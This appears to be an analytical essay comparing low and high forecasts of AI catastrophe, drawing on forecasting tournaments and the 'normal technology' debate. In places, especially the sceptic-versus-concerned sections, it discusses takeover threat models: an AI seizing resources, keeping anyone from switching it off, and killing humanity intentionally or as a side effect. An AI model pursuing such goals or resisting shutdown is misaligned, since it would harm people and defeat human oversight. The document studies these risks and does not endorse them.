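# The futures assumed by forecasters who give low estimates of AI catastrophe

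## Low estimates and the futures behind them

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) collects forecasts of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will destroy humanity or permanently take control from it. They range from under 0.01%, given by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to over 95%, given by the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Many generalist forecasters with a measured record of accuracy on questions about wars, markets and diplomacy also give low estimates. They typically put the chance that AI kills a large part of humanity this century at about 2%, and the chance of extinction well below 1%.

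Forecasters can't estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by counting past cases, because there are none. They have to assume something about how the rest of the century will go. In many of the futures behind low estimates, AI is an important but ordinary technology. It spreads slowly, stops improving, remains a tool, causes problems that people deal with as they arise, or is held back by governments. How much to trust a low estimate therefore depends a good deal on how plausible the assumed future is.

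### What the estimates count

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They gave probabilities for various global disasters and argued over them in teams. The organisers defined an AI *catastrophe* as an event in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humans within five years, and *extinction* as AI reducing the human population to below 5,000.

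Even the lower of these thresholds, 10%, is more than 800 million people at today's population. The Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about a fifth of the world, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, but both took decades, so it is unclear whether anything in recorded history would meet the threshold.

Estimates depend on the threshold of harm, even when opinions of AI stay the same. In the tournament, the generalists' median forecast was 2.13% for catastrophe by 2100 and 0.38% for extinction, according to Hadshar's summary of the results. The difference covers disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people but leave survivors. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a later panel considered the much lower threshold of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median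 generalist gave such an event a 70% chance by 2050.

*Existential catastrophe* is the loosest of the terms. Here it means extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, defines such a collapse as world output below $1 trillion a year, or a population below one million, for at least a million years. The philosopher Toby Ord uses a wider definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also includes several outcomes, among them permanent disempowerment, where people survive but no longer have any say over their future. Someone who expects humans to be well fed but dependent on machines could therefore give a probability of almost zero under Rosenberg and colleagues' definition and a high one under Ord's.

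A *low estimate* is a probability of about 2% or less for catastrophe, or 1% or less for extinction, by 2100. The date matters as much as the threshold. The sceptics Rosenberg and colleagues recruited gave a median of 0.12% for existential catastrophe by 2100, but a median of 30% for a broader set of bad outcomes, including very low well-being, over the next thousand years.

### Who superforecasters are

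Many of the best-known low estimates come from *superforecasters*, generalists with a record of accuracy on short-term questions in forecasting tournaments. The term comes from a contest that the research arm of the US intelligence community funded between 2011 and 2015, in which five university groups competed to predict hundreds of events, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea or movements in European bond yields. Forecasts were scored by the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, which penalized confident errors far more than cautious ones.

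*Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Good Judgment Project won in all four years. One of its methods was to select the most accurate 2% of its volunteers each year and have them work together. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that these people were highly accurate two years in a row, over hundreds of questions, whereas lucky guessers would have fallen back towards the average in the second year. The label "superforecaster" now also covers top performers from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains.

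That record is the reason to take superforecasters' estimates seriously. Few AI specialists have a comparable one, and Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may also be less prone to groupthink than people in the field. But they earned it on questions that resolved within months or a few years, mostly about politics and economics, and there is little evidence that the skill carries over to technical subjects, distant dates or unprecedented events. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute scored 38 of the tournament's short-range questions and found superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate. Superforecasters have done worse on recent AI progress. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that they and the general public had underestimated that progress the most.

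Training, teamwork and selection made forecasters more accurate, and Mellers and colleagues attribute more than half of that gain to a reduction in noise, meaning random scatter in people's judgments. Reducing scatter helps when errors point in different directions, but it would not correct an assumption that the whole group shared, such as a common picture of the coming century.

### Presupposing a future

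A forecaster's *default future* is the course of events they expect unless something unusual happens. An estimate presupposes that future if the forecaster would change the estimate a great deal after becoming sure that future would not happen.

The institute's 2026 survey tested for this by asking experts to forecast under different assumptions. Their median probability of catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if progress is slow up to 2030 and AI is a capable assistant to human workers. It was 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. A forecaster who gives those same two figures and also gives 2% overall is implicitly assigning almost no probability to rapid progress, since any substantial chance of it would raise the overall figure above 2%.

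Rosenberg and colleagues found their sceptics "somewhat anchored" on the idea that the world usually changes slowly, which made a rapid end of humanity look unlikely. The worried participants started from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. Neither starting point is a finding about AI, but each affects how surprising a catastrophe would seem. The sceptics would see it as a startling exception, while the worried group would see it as a repeat of what had happened to other species. Even so, the worried group's median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, so most of them also thought survival more likely than not.

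Nobody can forecast eighty years ahead without assuming a default future, and if the slow future is overwhelmingly likely, the low estimate is correct. But forecasters need to give evidence for that default, because their estimate depends so heavily on it.

### The benign futures and the dangerous one

People with high estimates have in mind the *continued-scaling world*. "Scaling" means improving AI by adding computing power and data. In this world, capabilities keep rising on trend and have large effects within years, including AI that speeds up its own improvement by doing AI research. One common measure of the trend is the *time horizon*, the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled human needs for it. Another is a milestone that *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calls the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would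 sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The continued-scaling world is dangerous because most routes to catastrophe pass through it, but catastrophe is not part of its definition.

In a *slow-diffusion world*, capabilities may keep rising too, but their effects spread over decades because firms, professions and laws take that long to change. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known account in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not rule out large effects.

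A *plateau world* is one in which AI stops improving, or nearly stops, below the level at which it could cause a catastrophe. Developers might run out of ways to improve it, or of money, chips or electricity. The halt has to come below that level because a halt above it would leave the danger in place.

People often confuse slow diffusion with a plateau in AI capabilities, partly because both would show up as years of modest economic statistics. Under slow diffusion, laboratories can keep producing much better models while offices and hospitals go on much as before. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, some readers took it as support for the normal-technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, replied that these readers might not have understood the thesis. A disappointing model is a *signpost*, an observable event much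 more likely in one future than in another, but it points to a plateau rather than to slow diffusion.

*Tool-like AI* does bounded tasks under human direction and does not pursue its own goals over long periods, though it may be extremely capable within those bounds. Much of the disagreement among specialists seems to depend on whether they see AI this way. Growiec and Prettner cite a 2025 study by Field that found two camps, one that views AI as a controllable tool and gives low estimates, and another that views it as an uncontrollable agent and gives high ones.

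*Muddling through* means that society avoids catastrophe by making many small corrections after problems appear, without a master plan. Some forecasters in the 2026 survey reasoned this way, expecting warning events to lead to protective rules before any disaster could reach 10% of the population.

In a *governed slowdown*, states or companies deliberately slow AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a strong version, which would need all the relevant companies and governments to take part. This future is a slightly odd basis for a low estimate, because governments would be unlikely to accept the downsides of a slowdown unless they thought the risk was high. A forecaster who relies on it therefore expects other people to be more alarmed than the forecaster's own estimate suggests they should be.

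Muddling through can involve plenty of regulation, so it is easy to confuse with a governed slowdown. Muddling through responds to particular harms while development continues, whereas a slowdown limits the speed of development, ideally before harm occurs. On June 12, 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models that had already been released. That order is closer to muddling through because it restricted who could use existing systems, not how fast the company could build the next one. A cap on the computing power used to train new models would be a slowdown.

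Several of the benign futures can come true together because they concern different things. A plateau concerns AI's capabilities, slow diffusion concerns its spread, tool-like AI concerns the kind of system people build, and the remaining two concern how society responds. Forecasters do combine them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) hold that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects, and they also want defences against its risks to centre on societal resilience. Because the benign futures can overlap, adding up their probabilities and subtracting the total from one does not give the probability of the dangerous future.

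### Two routes to a low estimate

A forecaster may give a low estimate of AI catastrophe because they think the dangerous future is unlikely to arrive, or because they accept that it may well arrive but think people would very probably survive it. The first forecaster assigns that future a low *world weight*, meaning the probability that it comes about. The second assigns it a low *conditional risk*, meaning the probability of catastrophe if it does come about.

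A low estimate can reflect doubt that scaling will continue or a belief that catastrophe is unlikely even if it does. For example, two forecasters who count only the risk in a future of continued scaling could both arrive at 1%. One might give that future a 5% chance and put the risk within it at 20%. The other might give it an 80% chance and put the risk within it at a little over 1%. If capabilities stay on trend and the large effects begin to appear, the first forecaster has to move towards 20%, while the second hardly moves. Changing the second forecaster's mind would take evidence about how very capable systems behave or how well people could defend themselves.

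Growiec and Prettner illustrate the contrast with invented probabilities for views they match to real forecasts. In "Nothing Ever Changes", which they match to the superforecasters' 0.38%, AI that outperforms humans at every economically valuable task has only a 20% chance of arriving. In "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI", which they match to LeCun's view, it has a 50% chance, but the total probability of disaster is far lower because each later step towards it gets 1%. Even in the first case, the low chance of such AI arriving explains less of the estimate than the name suggests. If such AI were certain to arrive, the estimate would rise only from 0.38% to 1.9%.

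Real forecasters are harder to sort. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that in 2022 the tournament's superforecasters gave a 13% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070. AGI is, broadly, AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work, though each study words it differently. The 13% figure suggests that they gave low estimates of catastrophe because they put little weight on futures with AGI. The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study seem to be the opposite case. They gave a 90% chance that AI would beat humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, but only a 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe. Yet their median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, so they expected highly capable AI to transform the world slowly. Someone who expects AGI this century doesn't necessarily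 expect the continued-scaling world, and what looks like a low estimate of the risk from AGI may partly reflect an expectation that AI will spread slowly.

Some arguments clearly belong to the conditional-risk route. In the rationales that Hadshar collects, several tournament teams pointed out that killing all but 5,000 people would be hard, because many more than that live on remote islands and in forests, and an AI would have little reason to hunt them down. This argument does not depend on a benign future. It is much stronger against extinction than against catastrophe, since the deaths of people in cities would be enough for a catastrophe.

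The benign futures divide in the same way. A plateau, slow diffusion and a governed slowdown are each incompatible with continued scaling, so expecting one of them lowers an estimate by making continued scaling less probable. Tool-like AI and muddling through are compatible with it. Capabilities could rise on trend and transform the economy within years while the systems remained tools, or while people kept patching the damage in time. A forecaster who expects either of these is claiming that continued scaling is survivable. The distinction matters because news about the speed of AI progress can overturn a low estimate of the first kind while leaving one of the second kind almost unchanged.

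## What forecasters with low estimates say they expect

The best evidence of the futures forecasters had in mind comes from two projects in which the Forecasting Research Institute had people write down their reasons, which a median such as 0.38% doesn't show. These were the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 and a smaller follow-up in 2023.

### The 2022 tournament

Participants worked through four stages, revising their forecasts and written rationales as they discussed them with a team. The organisers gave prizes for good rationales. To reward accuracy on questions that nobody could check for decades, they used *reciprocal scoring* for dates after 2030. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, earning a higher score the closer those predictions were.

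Hadshar gives the medians for AI, from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The two groups differed about timing as well as about the total. Subtracting one median from another gives only a rough estimate, but by that measure the superforecasters placed more than nine-tenths of their extinction risk after 2050, compared with a little under two-thirds for the experts.

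The superforecasters took the danger from AI seriously. They gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, higher than the chance they gave AI, but they thought extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share.

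People with better reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted other people's forecasts, gave lower estimates. The median for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. This may not be a reason to prefer the low numbers. The superforecasters outscored the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social circle who have spent a lot of time comparing forecasts, so they may already know each other's opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between accuracy on the tournament's short-range questions and beliefs about existential risk, so that accuracy doesn't favour either side.

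The gap between the groups may partly reflect who took part. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, according to figures quoted in the discussion beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Worry about AI is common in that movement. The announcement also reports that people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war. This suggests that forecasters differed in general outlook, not only in what they knew about AI. Such a difference would also help explain why four months of paid argument changed so few minds on either side, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

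### The reasons the teams wrote down

Each team summarised its members' arguments, and most of the arguments for low estimates fit one or another of the benign futures.

Several teams in the tournament, which closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, expected something like a plateau. One called current research a dead end for AGI, and others thought AGI would need one or more paradigm shifts, whose dates nobody can predict. Teams also cited failed forecasts of imminent AGI, such as those of the futurist Ray Kurzweil. One team expected governments, protesters and criminals to slow AI development, and at times reverse it, by poisoning training data or sabotaging server farms. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was himself more worried, recalled afterwards that many colleagues suspected recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He guessed that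 about half of the disagreement over whether AI would have a big impact was about how powerful it would be this century.

Other teams assumed that AI would remain a tool because people would keep it away from anything dangerous. Their most careful example was nuclear weapons. They argued that a nuclear exchange has built-in delays, so an AI's speed would add little to the decision while creating a new way to misread a sensor, and no government would have a reason to hand over control. The teams also recorded the objection that armed forces do want faster decisions and that people hand things over for convenience. The argument also covers only the access that people choose to give, and an AI might break into a system without it. Other forecasters expected separate AIs with one narrow job each, or AIs that checked one another.

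Forecasters also often expected the world to muddle through. The optimists on one team mostly thought that regulation and control would develop if and when AI became a risk. Another team pointed out that an AI trying to take over chip supplies, mines and robot factories would have to do so in full view of several nuclear-armed states. A third noted that forecasters tend to underrate defence when they have no past cases to go on. Only a few remarks came close to describing a governed slowdown. One forecaster thought that the countries where AI researchers want to live could pass laws that discouraged their work and pushed it in safer directions.

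Hadshar does not list slow diffusion among the main arguments about risk, which is surprising because it mattered so much to the sceptics a year later. Perhaps forecasters who doubted that AGI would arrive in time saw no need to ask how quickly it would spread.

The teams also expanded on the argument that remote populations would survive, which does not assume a benign future. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and that perhaps ten thousand people belong to tribes with no outside contact. Another compared such people to raccoons, which humans have never bothered to exterminate because they pose no threat. Some forecasters added that an AI looking for resources would find far more in space, or that an AI hostile to humanity would rather control people than destroy them.

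These arguments work best against an AI that has to hunt people down, and much less well against one that kills by accident. Teams with higher estimates described an AI that removes oxygen from the air to stop metal corroding, or cools the planet to suit its servers. In either case, the people in the Sahara would die along with everyone else. A forecaster who relies on remote populations is therefore also assuming that AI will not reshape the whole planet this century, which is easier to assume if one expects technology to develop slowly.

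### Eight weeks of argument

The tournament's organisers worried that the superforecasters had never properly heard the case for concern, or that the experts had never met a thoughtful sceptic. The organisers tested this in April and May 2023 with an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds.

Rosenberg and colleagues recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the probability of extinction below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited eleven concerned participants, whom they expected to give more than 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, had recommended many of the concerned group. The sceptics read essays making the case for concern and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had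 a call with someone from the other group. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Neither group's median forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100 changed much. The sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to the political attention that followed the release of GPT-4, not to anything the sceptics had said. Each side could list the other's best arguments in nearly the other's own terms, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why they still disagreed.

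The organisers also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, an outcome that a few survivors in remote places would not prevent. The sceptics' median rose to 1% and the concerned group's to 32%. So the difficulty of killing the last few people explains a good part of the sceptics' very low figure for existential catastrophe, but the concerned group's median was still about thirty times the sceptics' on a question where that difficulty didn't matter.

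The study included only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how common either view is. It is more useful as a record of what sceptics think when pressed for eight weeks.

### Powerful AI by 2100, human control until 2450

The sceptics gave a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. Powerful AI meant AI that outdoes humans in nearly all economically relevant domains. The test was demanding, as more than 60% of a standing panel of economists would have to agree that AI had reached this level.

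The two groups disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as AI having at least as much power relative to humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three of the eleven sceptics answering "never".

A survey of outcomes by 2100, suggested by one of the participants, comes closest to showing directly what future each side assumed. The columns show the groups' median probabilities, so they don't add up to 100%. Well-being is the median country's life rating out of 10, which was about 5.7 in 2020–2022.

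| Outcome by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI in use, well-being between 4 and 8 | 25.5% | 10% |
| Powerful AI exists but is not in wide use | 20.4% | 4% |
| Powerful AI in use, well-being above 8 | 13.5% | 38% |
| No powerful AI | 10% | 12% |
| Well-being below 4, mainly through deliberate misuse | 4% | 2% |
| Well-being below 4, without anyone intending it | 2.5% | 1% |
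| Population falls by more than half, short of extinction | 1% | 5% |
| Extinction through human misuse of AI | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| Extinction that AI brings about intentionally | 0.02% | 12% |
| Extinction by accident or side effect | 0.01% | 3% |

The concerned group gave a much better world nearly three times the probability that the sceptics gave it. The sceptics put more weight on middle outcomes, in which powerful AI exists but life continues at roughly its present level, or hardly anyone uses the AI. Extinction and near-utopia would both require AI to transform the world within a lifetime, and the sceptics doubted that it would. They did expect some bad outcomes by 2100, but these mostly involved misery rather than mass death.

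The sceptics also gave a 2% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in any year up to 2070, while the concerned group gave 43%. The highest forecast among the sceptics, 11.2%, was below the lowest in the concerned group, 15%.

The organisers used written rationales and three follow-up calls to gather explanations of how AI could outdo people at nearly all cognitive work by 2100 and not take over for another 350 years. Some sceptics expected a long tail of important tasks that still needed people, as had happened with self-driving cars, where the last few per cent of situations took years longer than the rest. Physical skill might lag far behind reasoning, and without it an AI would struggle to gather power in the physical world. Training text might run out. Firms or governments might also decline to deploy AI because it cost too much or because they had decided against it. This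 last explanation accounts for the 20.4% in the table, which combines a governed slowdown with the ordinary reasons for not adopting a new technology.

None of these delays obviously lasts for centuries. Robots might take decades longer than software, but it is hard to see why they would take until 2450. The wording of the question probably explains part of the late date. AI would not count as having displaced people if it did nearly all the work but people still owned the companies and made the laws. Some sceptics expected AI to stay more like a tool than an agent, or to be an agent that human institutions or other AIs kept in check. Others thought that people and machines might gradually merge. The 2450 date therefore reflects beliefs about who will be in control as well as how fast AI will advance. The organisers treat their explanation of the date as preliminary.

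### Why the sceptics expected slow change

Blake, a sceptic (the study uses aliases), said that old technologies tend to last longer than predicted because people are attached to them and generations resist change. James said that his view would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century, because he expected AGI to take a long time to arrive, some time to become misaligned, and then a long time to try to kill everyone. Like James, the sceptics as a group largely placed the danger after 2100. For a set of severe outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being, they gave 7.6% before 2100, 12% in the following century and 20% between 2200 and 3023. The concerned group gave 35%, 3% and 1% for the same periods.

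Kim gave the most detailed argument against a sudden acceleration. Many technologies help to improve themselves. Trucks carry truck parts and computer chips help engineers design better chips, yet none of these feedback loops has led to runaway growth. Kim also argued that AI research was not short of very talented people. The leading companies employed only a few hundred such people each, out of millions in the world, because hiring a thousand times more would cost too much. An AI researcher that cost about as much as a human one might therefore change very little. Xander, from the concerned group, replied that the supply of people inventing things has been the main limit on growth throughout history, and that a company can build a data centre much faster than humans can raise a generation of scientists. Kim had already conceded that things would be different if AI researchers became much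 more cost-effective than people. So their disagreement is largely about the price of AI labour, which is observable.

The sceptics agreed that an AI might have dangerous goals but saw no reason to think this likely. Blake asked who would bother to wipe out every last cockroach. Others argued that violence and deception have serious drawbacks and that systems trained on human writing would pick up human values. The concerned group replied that an AI could threaten people without hating them, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no one able to switch the AI off. Most of the sceptics accepted that this was possible but wanted to see it happen in a real system before giving it much weight. They said that demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would persuade them more than further theory.

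They were also confident in society's response. James compared humanity to an immune system. People react when an AI does something bad, he said, so an early accident need not lead to a worse one. He also described a "warning paradox", in which his own forecast was low partly because AI-safety researchers gave high ones and worked to reduce the risk. The concerned group answered that regulation usually comes years after the first problems and that the world's record on nuclear weapons and climate change is poor. James's low estimate is hard to use as a reason to relax, because it depends partly on other people continuing to take the risk seriously.

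These disputes rested on a disagreement about which outcome needs explaining. The sceptics saw extinction as the end of a long chain in which someone has to build a superintelligence, it has to have the wrong goals, every safeguard has to fail and the killing has to succeed. Multiplying the probabilities of those steps gives a tiny number. The concerned group instead multiplied the probabilities of the things that have to go right for people to survive. Teshi, in the concerned group, described the sceptics as reasoning from "default-success" and the concerned group as reasoning from "default-failure". Both calculations are arithmetically sound, but the answer depends on which outcome a forecaster expects if nothing special intervenes.

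Blake addressed the question most directly in a call with Wesley, who was in the concerned group. Blake distrusted elaborate theories about the future because the world is too complex for them. Elsewhere he cited the "population bomb" and the Y2K computer bug as predictions of disaster that had seemed well reasoned but did not come true. Wesley asked, "Why does the complexity save you?" He wanted to know why, if nobody can predict how things will go, people should come out fine in 99% of the possible outcomes. Blake admitted that existing safeguards did not look sufficient and that he did not know whether better ones would arrive in time. He expected them to be haphazard and partly effective. Wesley could not see how that justified a risk estimate of about one in a thousand.

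Wesley made the stronger argument in this exchange. Complexity is a good reason to distrust any particular story about how AI kills everyone, but on its own it leaves a forecaster uncertain about survival. To put the risk at one in a thousand, Blake also has to believe that nearly all of the unforeseen futures are safe. The evidence for this is that people have lived through every new technology so far and most predicted disasters have not happened. That record would be decisive if AI were much like earlier technologies, but it is a much weaker guide if AI is different. The sceptics' low estimates depend heavily on the judgement that AI is similar, and their arguments about cockroaches and the Sahara cannot settle whether it is.

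### Expectations in spring 2026

Both projects are now several years old. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel provides more recent views by regularly surveying experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026.

The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also had to cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the superforecasters' median date was 2047 and the experts' was 2050.

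Together, the superforecasters' two medians imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2047. In 2022, the tournament's superforecasters gave a 13% chance by 2070. The estimates have clearly risen, though the size of the increase is uncertain because the definitions differ and the respondents are not all the same people.

The superforecasters expected faster near-term progress than the experts. They expected AI to reach an 80% success rate by 2028 on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, while the experts expected this by 2030. Both groups thought that at the end of 2026, the longest tasks AI could complete at that rate would be ones that take a person about three and a half hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR estimated this length at three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

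The panel also repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how much AI will matter by 2040. The question uses a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which ranks credit cards as a technology of the decade (level 7), electricity as one of the century (8), agriculture as one of the millennium (9) and the rise of humans as one of the epoch (10). Among superforecasters who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice the experts' rise, and the most common choice moved from a technology of the decade in 2025 to a technology of the century by 2026.

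People who expect AI to spread slowly often compare it to electricity, so the new favourite is compatible with an ordinary future. The rest of the distribution fits that future less well. Superforecasters gave a 23% chance to level 9 and 8.5% to level 10, or nearly one chance in three that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as farming did. About 70% still expected AI's effect on the United States over the next twenty years to be positive. But a forecaster who holds these views now has to justify a low estimate by arguing that AI's effects will arrive slowly enough to manage, or that people can survive them if they come quickly, rather than mainly by doubting that AGI will arrive this century.

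## Slow diffusion and the view of AI as a normal technology

The best-developed argument that AI's effects will arrive slowly enough to manage comes from Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton. In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predicted that AI would take decades to transform the economy and society. They called this the median outcome but attached no probabilities to it. They also consider numerical estimates of AI catastrophe ungrounded, so the essay does not contain a low estimate. To get from slow diffusion to a figure such as 1%, a forecaster has to add several premises that are harder to defend than slow diffusion itself.

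### Four stages and their speed limits

The essay divides technological change into four stages. *Invention* is the development of new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. *Innovation* turns those methods into products. *Adoption* is the decision by a person, team or firm to use a product. *Diffusion* covers the changes to working processes, organisations, laws and norms that let people make full use of the product, as *Lab vs. Life* explains in a commentary on the essay.

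Narayanan, presenting the Knight First Amendment Institute essay at a World Bank conference, gave each stage its own obstacles and its own measure of progress:

| Stage | Example | What slows it down | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Researchers crowd around the same ideas | Benchmarks |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Models can do things that they can't yet do reliably | Studies of whether a product helps its users |
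| Adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Users need time to learn, and worry about safety | Surveys |
| Diffusion | Software tailored to each user | Firms, laws and norms have to change | Economic statistics |

Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, therefore measure only the earliest stage. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but a lawyer's job isn't answering exam questions. Even a useful product may go unused. Narayanan told the publisher Tim O'Reilly in 2025 that, about a year after the first "reasoning" models came out, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of its paying users were using them on a given day. The last stage can stall for much longer. Air traffic control still depends on mid-20th-century technology, although the harm from failing to modernise it is obvious.

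Slow adoption can also hold back invention, because developers learn from how people use a product. The chess program AlphaZero surpassed every human player after three hours of training against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data, but this took more than two decades because each expansion had to be safe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of the economy to resemble driving more than chess. Much of what a firm knows is secret or unwritten, and nobody can run thousands of quick experiments on patients or economic policy.

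The strong form of the argument is that slow deployment also slows the growth of capabilities. The weak form, which Narayanan and Kapoor emphasised in their restatement of September 2025, is only that the effects will be gradual. The weak form is easier to defend, because developers can train AI without waiting for customers on tasks where a computer can check the answers. But it is less reassuring, because it is consistent with very capable systems existing for years before most of the economy uses them.

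### What electricity and hospitals can tell us

Electricity is the main historical example of slow diffusion. Inventors produced a practical light bulb in 1879, but by the turn of the century only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, according to figures from the economic historian Paul David quoted in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*. Early electric factories gained little until owners realised that they could give each machine its own small motor, instead of driving them all from one central engine, and reorganised their factories to suit. DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, says that factories took nearly half a century to do this and that computers followed the same pattern.

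This history is good evidence that there will be a delay, but weak evidence about how long it will last. Factory owners had to buy motors, put up new buildings and retrain their workers. An office that wants to use AI already has computers and an internet connection, and its staff can instruct the AI in plain English. The IMF (2025) draws a similar lesson from information technology. It expects AI to affect productivity sooner than earlier general-purpose technologies did, though perhaps without the spectacular growth that some enthusiasts predict.

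The essay's other main evidence comes from work where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier examined about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these programs used decades-old statistical methods. Safety was a major reason, because nobody can anticipate every way a complicated model might fail. For example, Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests. In use, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration also encourage caution.

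The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) replied that these examples come from the most careful adopters, while the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. The AI Futures Project also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which adoption among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These staff mostly started using chatbots on their own, without the involvement of their hospitals or law firms.

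The AI Futures Project has the better argument about how fast people start to consult AI, but the essay has better evidence on how fast organisations let AI act without supervision. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still decides how to treat the patient, so hospitals may still be slow to give AI any authority. However, the essay treats institutional caution as a limit on risky uses, and that limit is weak if employees can get around it.

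### From slow spread to low risk

Slow diffusion does not by itself make catastrophe unlikely, and its best-known advocates don't say that it does. Narayanan and Kapoor write that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, so a reader can consistently accept one and doubt the other. A forecaster who gives a low estimate because AI will spread slowly needs something like the following premises:

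1. AI can cause a catastrophe only after many organisations have deployed it.
2. If a few people or systems could cause one without wide deployment, defences would stop them.
3. Society will use the extra time to protect itself.
4. The slow transition, or the protection built up during it, will last until 2100.

It is unclear how far ahead Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast extends, so it is hard to tell how well it supports a low estimate for 2100. They say they don't expect progress to stop at the end of the period they describe, and they don't know what comes next. They compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could have prepared for factories but not for computers or electricity. The AI Futures Project guessed from this comparison that the essay covers roughly 50 to 100 years. If it covers 50, the forecast ends in 2075 and doesn't address the last 25 years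 before 2100. If it covers 100, slow diffusion could justify a low estimate for 2100 simply because it delays the danger beyond that year, as it partly did for the sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration.

Extra time helps only if people use it to prepare, and a forecaster can't assume they will use all of it. In 2026, the authors themselves described the US government's record on preparing for AI risks as underwhelming, and could cite little beyond a letter in which members of Congress urged better coordination on cyber risks. Time may still help without a federal plan, because companies fix their own software and researchers learn from minor failures.

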